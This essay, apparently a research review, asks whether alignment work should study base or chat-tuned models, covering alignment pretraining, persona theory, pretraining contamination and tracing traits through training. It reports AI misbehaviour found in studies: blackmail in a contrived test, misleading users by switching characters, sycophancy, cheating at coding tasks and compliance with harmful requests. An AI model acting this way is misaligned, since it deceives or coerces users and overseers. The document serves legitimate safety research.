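|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect. On the covered questions, they reduced misaligned answers by 36 percentage points in the base model, and a difference of 29 points remained after post-training. The effect was almost as large on the held-back questions, so the model had not simply memorised what to do in each situation.

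The documents about bad behaviour raised the base model's rate of misaligned answers by 6 points on the covered questions and had almost no effect on the others. After post-training, however, that model gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. But the effect also depended on timing. When they added such documents only near the end of base training, misaligned answers rose to between 67% and 74% on the covered questions, and remained more common than in the ordinary model after post-training.

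A model that guesses between two answers will pick the misaligned one 50% of the time, so the ordinary base model's 45% is weak evidence that it learned from web text to expect bad behaviour from AI. It was also the model most affected by the order of the answers, which would pull its score towards 50% because each score is an average over both orders. This may account for some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models. Guessing can't explain the low rates after training on text about good behaviour, or the high rates when text about bad behaviour was added late in training, because both are too far from 50%.

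The experiment partly answers Hubinger's doubt about the effect of discussing misalignment. Training text about AI can clearly affect models' choices, at least on this kind of test. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, including the neutral and positive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of warnings about misalignment. The added documents were also much more focused than ordinary writing. The researchers also tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this had much less effect. That result counts against Marks and colleagues' hope that stories about good AI will provide role models, though larger models might learn more from such stories.

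The design supports causal claims, but the researchers had the resources for only one run per condition, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance. Their post-training was also a weak test of what survives it, because its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. OLMo 3 7B, an ordinary assistant trained without the added documents, gave the misaligned answer to 14% of the covered questions under the same prompt. That rate is nearly as low as that of the best model in the table, so good results on this test evidently don't require special pretraining.

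The intervention had two further limits. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a separate test of personality traits such as narcissism. Training on documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect models from emergent misalignment, as it might have if the documents had given the assistant a firmly good character. A model may have learned what an AI would choose in a described situation without acquiring traits that persist through further training.

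### Agency outside the character

If the assistant's character explains all its goal-directed behaviour, researchers can make the assistant safe by giving that character good intentions. Marks and colleagues do not assume that the character explains all of this behaviour, and they compare several possibilities.

| View | Where goal-directed behaviour comes from | Would understanding the character be enough? |
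|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters that the network simulates | Yes |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that switches between them | Not always |
| Shoggoth, after a fictional monster | The network itself, which plays the character for its own purposes | No |

The router is the least familiar of these. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob truthfully says that he doesn't know, so the system misleads the user without any character lying. A researcher who looked for signs of deception in Bob's thoughts might find none.

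The text that assistants write outside the chat format gives some evidence against the shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a poem about cats without the usual chat labels, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest. A network with its own goals would presumably show more sign of them in such text. But assistants do not purely predict text either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its preferred result when predicting a user's coin flip, and it always changed the subject when asked to continue a document with instructions for making anthrax. Marks and colleagues think these observations do little to decide between the views, since most of the views can explain them.

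Reinforcement learning poses a greater challenge for the theory. AlphaZero learned to play chess with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can develop without any characters from text. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models may differ: post-training may add little that is new, and adapting an existing character is an easy way for a network to do well in training. They compare this reuse to evolution, which turned the same bones into arms, wings and flippers.

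Both reasons depend on how developers train their models. The first has weakened as developers have used a larger share of training compute for reinforcement learning. The second holds as long as developers reward behaviour that a human-like character could plausibly show, such as giving good advice in a conversation. It might fail if they train models to control hundreds of factories from sensor readings, because no character in the pretraining text does anything similar. However, newer pretraining text contains a great deal about AI assistants, which gives later models a more detailed character to adapt.

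Marks and colleagues did not find their theory any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. This is their impression rather than a measurement, and they list the effect of more reinforcement learning as an open question. A reader of their post called this question especially important and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which training for agency begins to change models significantly once it uses more computing power than pretraining.

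The evidence from inside networks may also be biased towards the theory. Marks and colleagues warn that features a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later. Suppose an assistant has 600 reused features and 400 new ones, and researchers can interpret half of the reused ones but only a tenth of the new ones. They would understand 300 reused features and 40 new ones, and might report that 88% of the assistant's features come from pretraining when the true figure is 60%. Bolker made a similar criticism of fast-developing laboratory species. If reinforcement learning had produced a dangerous drive unlike anything in human text, it would probably be among the features that are hardest to interpret with current tools.

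### Whether assistants alone could have led to the theory

Most of the evidence for the persona theory comes from assistants. Emergent misalignment, the paperclip reply and the drift along the Assistant Axis all appeared in post-trained models, and researchers could have discovered them without using a base model. They might then have guessed that assistants behave like characters, because an assistant can play a pirate on request and because training one on old bird names makes it answer as if it were a different century.

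It is harder to show where the characters come from by studying only chat-tuned models. Post-training could in principle have taught an assistant to play roles, and a feature for villains could have formed while developers were training the model to avoid villainous replies. To rule this out, researchers needed to examine base models, as Lu and colleagues did when they added the axis to Gemma and Llama, or change the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did. Work on saved versions of OLMo provides the same kind of evidence, because it found directions for character traits after a tiny fraction of pretraining.

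Base models also made it easier to see the assistant as a character, separate from the network that produces it. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, explains that a user is talking to a character in an AI-generated story. In a base model, the character changes with the prompt, and a single page may contain several characters who disagree. An assistant usually presents the same character in every conversation, so it is natural to treat that character and the network as one thing. Janus described the distinction before most people had used an assistant. Someone might eventually have reached it from assistants alone, but they would have had to look past the consistency that post-training is meant to produce.

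## Whether base models would be a better choice

Comparisons with base models have corrected conclusions that researchers could easily have drawn from studying assistants alone, such as that post-training teaches every model to refuse, or that language models are overconfident by nature. The charge's fourth premise, that such comparisons would expose hidden errors, therefore holds for at least some traits. But base models may still be a poor standard object of study, because recent ones have learned from a lot of text that assistants wrote, and researchers often struggle to tell what a base model's output means.

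### How much assistant text base models have read

Researchers test a base model to find out what pretraining produces on its own. GPT-3 suited this purpose well because its training text dated from before chatbots became popular. Newer base models learn from a web that contains more AI-generated text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026, and used the oldest pages, which are very unlikely to contain such text, to correct for false positives. They estimate that by August 2026 a language model had written or edited text on 24% of pages, and that this share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, so developers who favour well-known sites will collect less AI-generated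 text.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examined text that developers have already selected for pretraining. In two large public collections, a detector's estimate of how much of the text was AI-written stayed flat until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, then rose sharply. Phrases typical of chatbots, such as "as a large language model", followed the same trend. Neither study measured how much of the text consists of conversations with chatbots, which is the most relevant kind of contamination. An article that someone polished with ChatGPT also counts as AI text, but it would teach a model much less about how an assistant behaves.

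Developers also add assistant text deliberately. The Allen Institute for AI first trained OLMo 3 7B on about 5.9 trillion tokens, including web pages, academic documents and code. In a second stage, called midtraining, it used another 100 billion tokens to improve particular skills. The developers still call the result a base model, although about 6% of the midtraining tokens came from collections of instructions and replies, and about 8% from step-by-step reasoning mostly written by other models. In one of the instruction collections, they replaced the usual labels for turns with blank lines.

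Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B gave a usable answer as an assistant. It did so 0.6% of the time before midtraining and 14.5% afterwards, compared with 98% for the published assistant. Midtraining included instruction data but also a lot of mathematics and code, so the instruction data may not explain the whole increase. A researcher could reasonably use the term "base model" for the version before midtraining or the one after it, and the two would give very different impressions of what pretraining produces.

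Contamination can even make a base model misidentify its developer. Bill Yuchen Lin, who co-wrote *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, built a demo that lets people chat with base models. He found that Meta's Llama 3 8B base model often answered as if OpenAI had built it, likely because its training data included text written by or about ChatGPT.

Researchers can try to avoid contamination by using an old base model. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, compare OpenAI's davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests spread radioactive fallout. They had 16 models continue English texts from the first 500 words and measured how much the style differed from the original. Davinci-002 did well on an aspect of style that most of the others handled badly. But the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the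 original style overall, although its training text may include other models' output. The researchers found no base model that worked properly for Czech. Old models also differ from new ones in size, ability and the period their text covers, so contamination is only one possible reason for a difference between them.

### When a base model fails a test

A base model may fail a test only because of the prompt. Pythia 12B, for example, refused far more often when the prompt described a polite AI assistant. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama base models scored close to chance when the prompt contained no examples, with 48% on elementary mathematics and 60% on a test of truthfulness, both recast as classification tasks. The paper gives these scores as one reason to think the models had not seen the tests during training. This is a weak reason, because a model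 that had memorised the answers could still fail if the prompt did not make the task clear.

Rosser and Lee tested whether a base model scores low on a behaviour because it lacks the trait or because the prompt doesn't suit it. They compared the midtrained OLMo 3 7B, their base model, with a version they had fine-tuned themselves, on seven behaviours that included presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. In one test they started the base model's replies with "Okay", a common opening in its reasoning text, and in another they counted only usable answers. Both changes moved the base model's scores towards those of the fine-tuned model. For some behaviours they closed the gap entirely, but gaps remained for bold type, validating feelings and refusal. Without these changes, Rosser and Lee would have attributed to fine-tuning behaviours that the base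 model already showed whenever it stayed on task.

The same opening did not help the version saved before midtraining to answer as an assistant. Contamination therefore makes a base model easier to question, but it also makes the answers less informative about the rest of pretraining. Failures are hardest to interpret in the least contaminated base models.

Assistants have the opposite difficulty with tasks that suit base models. The base models that Milička and colleagues tested continued the passages, while assistants tended to summarise or evaluate them unless told to continue. Using the same prompt for both models puts one at a disadvantage, and tailoring the prompt to each model adds another difference between them. Researchers can limit the problem by testing each model with several prompts and reporting how much the results vary. If changing the prompt alters the result more than switching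 from the base model to the assistant does, researchers can learn little about training from the comparison.

### The case for studying assistants

Alignment failures do their harm in assistants, because people let assistants write code, send messages and run programs. Researchers could not test how a base model treats users instead, because a base model has no settled character.

Many of the failures that worry alignment researchers also require a system that works towards a result over many steps. Lambert shows figures from one day of reinforcement learning at Microsoft AI, in which the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A base model would rarely get far enough in such a task to show how it behaves under pressure. Weak assistants can have the same limitation. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a contrived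 test that gives a model an opportunity to blackmail someone. OLMo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity, so the absence of blackmail is poor evidence of good character.

The main reply to this case is that an assistant's behaviour may have a cause earlier in training, which studying only the assistant will not reveal. Rosser and Lee found evidence of this when they tried to remove behaviours by filtering the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned the midtrained OLMo on about 25,000 examples, scored each example for how much it seemed to encourage a behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not reduce the model's use of such phrases. Training on programming problems alone also brought out most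 of the behaviours. Refusal was the main exception, because filtering reduced it and programming problems did not produce it.

Rosser and Lee suspect that midtraining had already taught OLMo a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning could bring out. But most of the behaviours also appeared when they started from the version saved before midtraining and trained it four times as long. Filtering then worked somewhat better, but less well than they expected. Either earlier pretraining text had supplied much of the character, or it was spread too thinly across the fine-tuning examples for a filter to remove.

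A model's faults can also come from another assistant whose replies it was trained on. Google DeepMind trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and varied which model had written the replies. With replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new model showed two of Gemini's faults, resorting to blackmail in the contrived test and doubting that the year was 2026. With OLMo's original replies, which came from two other companies' models, it showed neither. The starting model and the prompts were the same, so the replies must have caused the difference. A third fault, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, depended little on which model had written the replies.

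Comparing Gemini's base model with its assistant would have correctly identified post-training as the source of the first two faults, but it would not have shown that an older assistant could pass them on. Since pretraining text increasingly comes from assistants too, one assistant's trait may well originate in another assistant.

### Comparing versions along the training run

Researchers can study a base model alongside its chat-tuned version instead of choosing one, and compare their activations as well as their replies. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, and found that differences in activations on the first few tokens of random text revealed what the training had been about.

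A matched pair of base and chat-tuned models cannot show which stage of post-training caused a change, and the stages are becoming more complicated. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train a separate specialist model for each of several subjects, then train the final model to learn from all of them. Researchers can find where a trait first appears by comparing versions of the model saved after each stage.

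In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models through post-training. At each point they asked 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. For the base models, they added "Response:" after each question to encourage an answer. Most of the change in the models' stances came during supervised fine-tuning, often very early.

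Bhatia and colleagues also made two assistants from each base model, one fine-tuned on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, and the other on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and replies. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, most of it within the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. The data differed in the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive. If they had made only the WildChat assistant, they might have concluded that fine-tuning makes models neutral.

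Preference training afterwards usually changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, although two of the three methods they tried made supportive answers on climate change 20 and 27 points more likely. They suggest the effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets express similar values. When they wrote pairs of replies with opposing views, one method, DPO, raised support on immigration by 53 points.

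*Where do LLM values come from* seems to disagree about preference training. It tested OLMo 3 7B after each training stage on 43,960 questions that set one value against another. Instruction fine-tuning made the model favour protective values, such as adapting answers to the user's age. DPO then partly reversed this, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers changed little. Many of the protective values were correlated with refusing requests, so the test partly measured how often the model refused.

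The largest models for which such a comparison exists are Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares the released models, which went through further stages such as reinforcement learning, with versions given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The results were very similar on tests of misaligned decisions, unsafe replies and cheating at programming tasks. Google DeepMind warns that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The comparison also cannot rule out an indirect effect of reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on an earlier model's replies can pass on traits that the earlier model acquired through reinforcement learning.

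### Tracing a trait to training examples

The disagreement about preference training is easier to resolve when researchers can read the training data. OLMo 3's preference data, Dolci, consists of about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire examined which concepts became active inside a model as it processed these pairs, and used this to predict which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken. The predictions closely matched the training results, with an R² of 0.9.

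DPO on Dolci made models better in general but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the increase in compliance to pairs in which the request was presented as fiction, the preferred reply complied and the rejected one refused. Bhatia and colleagues had found this kind of contrast to be rare in other preference data. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and whether preference training changes a model's values seems to depend mainly on the pairs used.

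Goodfire confirmed the diagnosis by correcting for the problem pairs in training, which kept a similar improvement in general ability without making the model less safe. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* reports a similar problem in OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the suspect pairs reduced this behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected replies reduced it by 78%. Other faults were harder to fix. Goodfire could only partly reduce the invented web links that DPO had encouraged, and could not fully stop the model from praising users for nonsensical ideas about physics. Goodfire sells software based on this work, but anyone can check its claims about Dolci because the data are public.

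The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data, saved versions, recipes and tests, so Goodfire's researchers could change one component and compare the result with the official model. They describe such fully open systems as necessary "model organisms" for safety research. Testing saved versions takes little computing, but repeating a training stage may take a lot. The extra reinforcement learning that produced OLMo 3.1 Think 32B took 21 days on 224 processors.

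Researchers use OLMo because its openness makes it convenient, much as biologists adopted the fruit fly, but this means that much of the detailed evidence about where traits come from now concerns one model family. They can't use OLMo to trace a trait it doesn't have, such as Gemini's blackmail. Google DeepMind addressed this by combining parts of the two models' training pipelines, and Goodfire repeated some of its work on Llama models. Even a well-controlled result may apply to only one family, as when random rewards improved Qwen but not the first OLMo models tested.

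### Dividing a trait between causes

A hypothetical example shows what these comparisons can and cannot establish. Suppose a trait appears in 45% of an assistant's answers, 30% of its base model's answers in the chat format, and 10% of the answers from a second base model trained the same way but without chatbot text.

| Models tested | What simple subtraction suggests |
|---|---|
| Assistant only | Nothing about the cause, though a researcher might credit post-training with all 45 points |
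| Assistant and its base model | Post-training added 15 points, and pretraining supplied 30 |
| The two base models | Chatbot text added 20 points, and the rest of pretraining supplied 10 |

Together, the comparisons divide the 45 points into 15 from post-training, 20 from contamination and 10 from the rest of pretraining. Even if this division is right, the 20 points from contamination come from text that other assistants wrote or inspired. Post-training, either of the model itself or of those other assistants, may therefore account for as many as 35 of the 45 points.

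But the division may be wrong, because nobody has given the second base model the same post-training. Let *y* be the percentage of its answers that would show the trait after that training. Post-training adds 45 − 30 = 15 points with chatbot text and *y* − 10 points without it. The two increases are equal only if *y* is 25. Two other possibilities fit the original three figures just as well.

| | Before post-training | After, if *y* = 40 | After, if *y* = 15 |
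|---|---|---|---|
| With chatbot text | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Without chatbot text | 10% | 40% | 15% |

Removing chatbot text from pretraining would lower the assistant's rate by only 5 points if *y* is 40, but by 30 points if *y* is 15. In the first case, the developer should concentrate on post-training. Subtracting one base model's rate from the other's gives an estimate of 20 points in both cases.

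Effects of this kind occur in real models. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B on the same clean text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. Li and colleagues found that the 4chan text had given the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which probably made toxicity easier to suppress. Steering differs from post-training, but the experiment on alignment pretraining showed a similar reversal after fine-tuning and DPO.

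Subtracting the rates can also make a difference in how often the models give usable answers look like a difference in the trait. Suppose 60% of the first base model's replies are usable, compared with 20% of the second's, and half of each model's usable answers show the trait. Counted over all replies, the rates are 30% and 10%, as before. Among usable answers, both are 50%, compared with 45% for an assistant whose replies are all usable. Chatbot text would then have taught the model to answer in the chat format without affecting the trait, and post-training would have made the trait slightly rarer. Counting only usable answers is also risky, because a weak model may give them only to the easier questions.

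Another difficulty is that removing text is different from replacing it. Google DeepMind identified the roughly 5% of prompts that had led either model to role-play. Replacing Gemini's replies to these prompts with OLMo's prevented the blackmail, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. Similar behaviour in the remaining replies seems to have been enough to cause the blackmail. Likewise, a base model trained without chatbot text has to be trained on other text or on less text, and either could change the trait.

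### Which model suits which question

The best object of study therefore depends on what researchers want to know.

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Does this product show the trait? | The assistant, in conditions close to real use |
| Did the trait exist before post-training? | The assistant and its base model, each with several prompts |
| Which stage or examples introduced it? | Saved versions from an open pipeline, then models retrained on altered data |
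| Does it depend on the post-training recipe? | Several assistants made from one base model |
| Did chatbot text in pretraining cause it? | Models pretrained with and without such text, before and after the same post-training |
| Do language models in general show it? | Base models and assistants from several families |

Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining, so most won't be able to determine the effect of chatbot text in the pretraining data. Testing a released base model alongside its assistant takes little compute. If only the assistant shows the trait, researchers should try other prompts on the base model, and perhaps a little fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, before concluding that post-training caused it.
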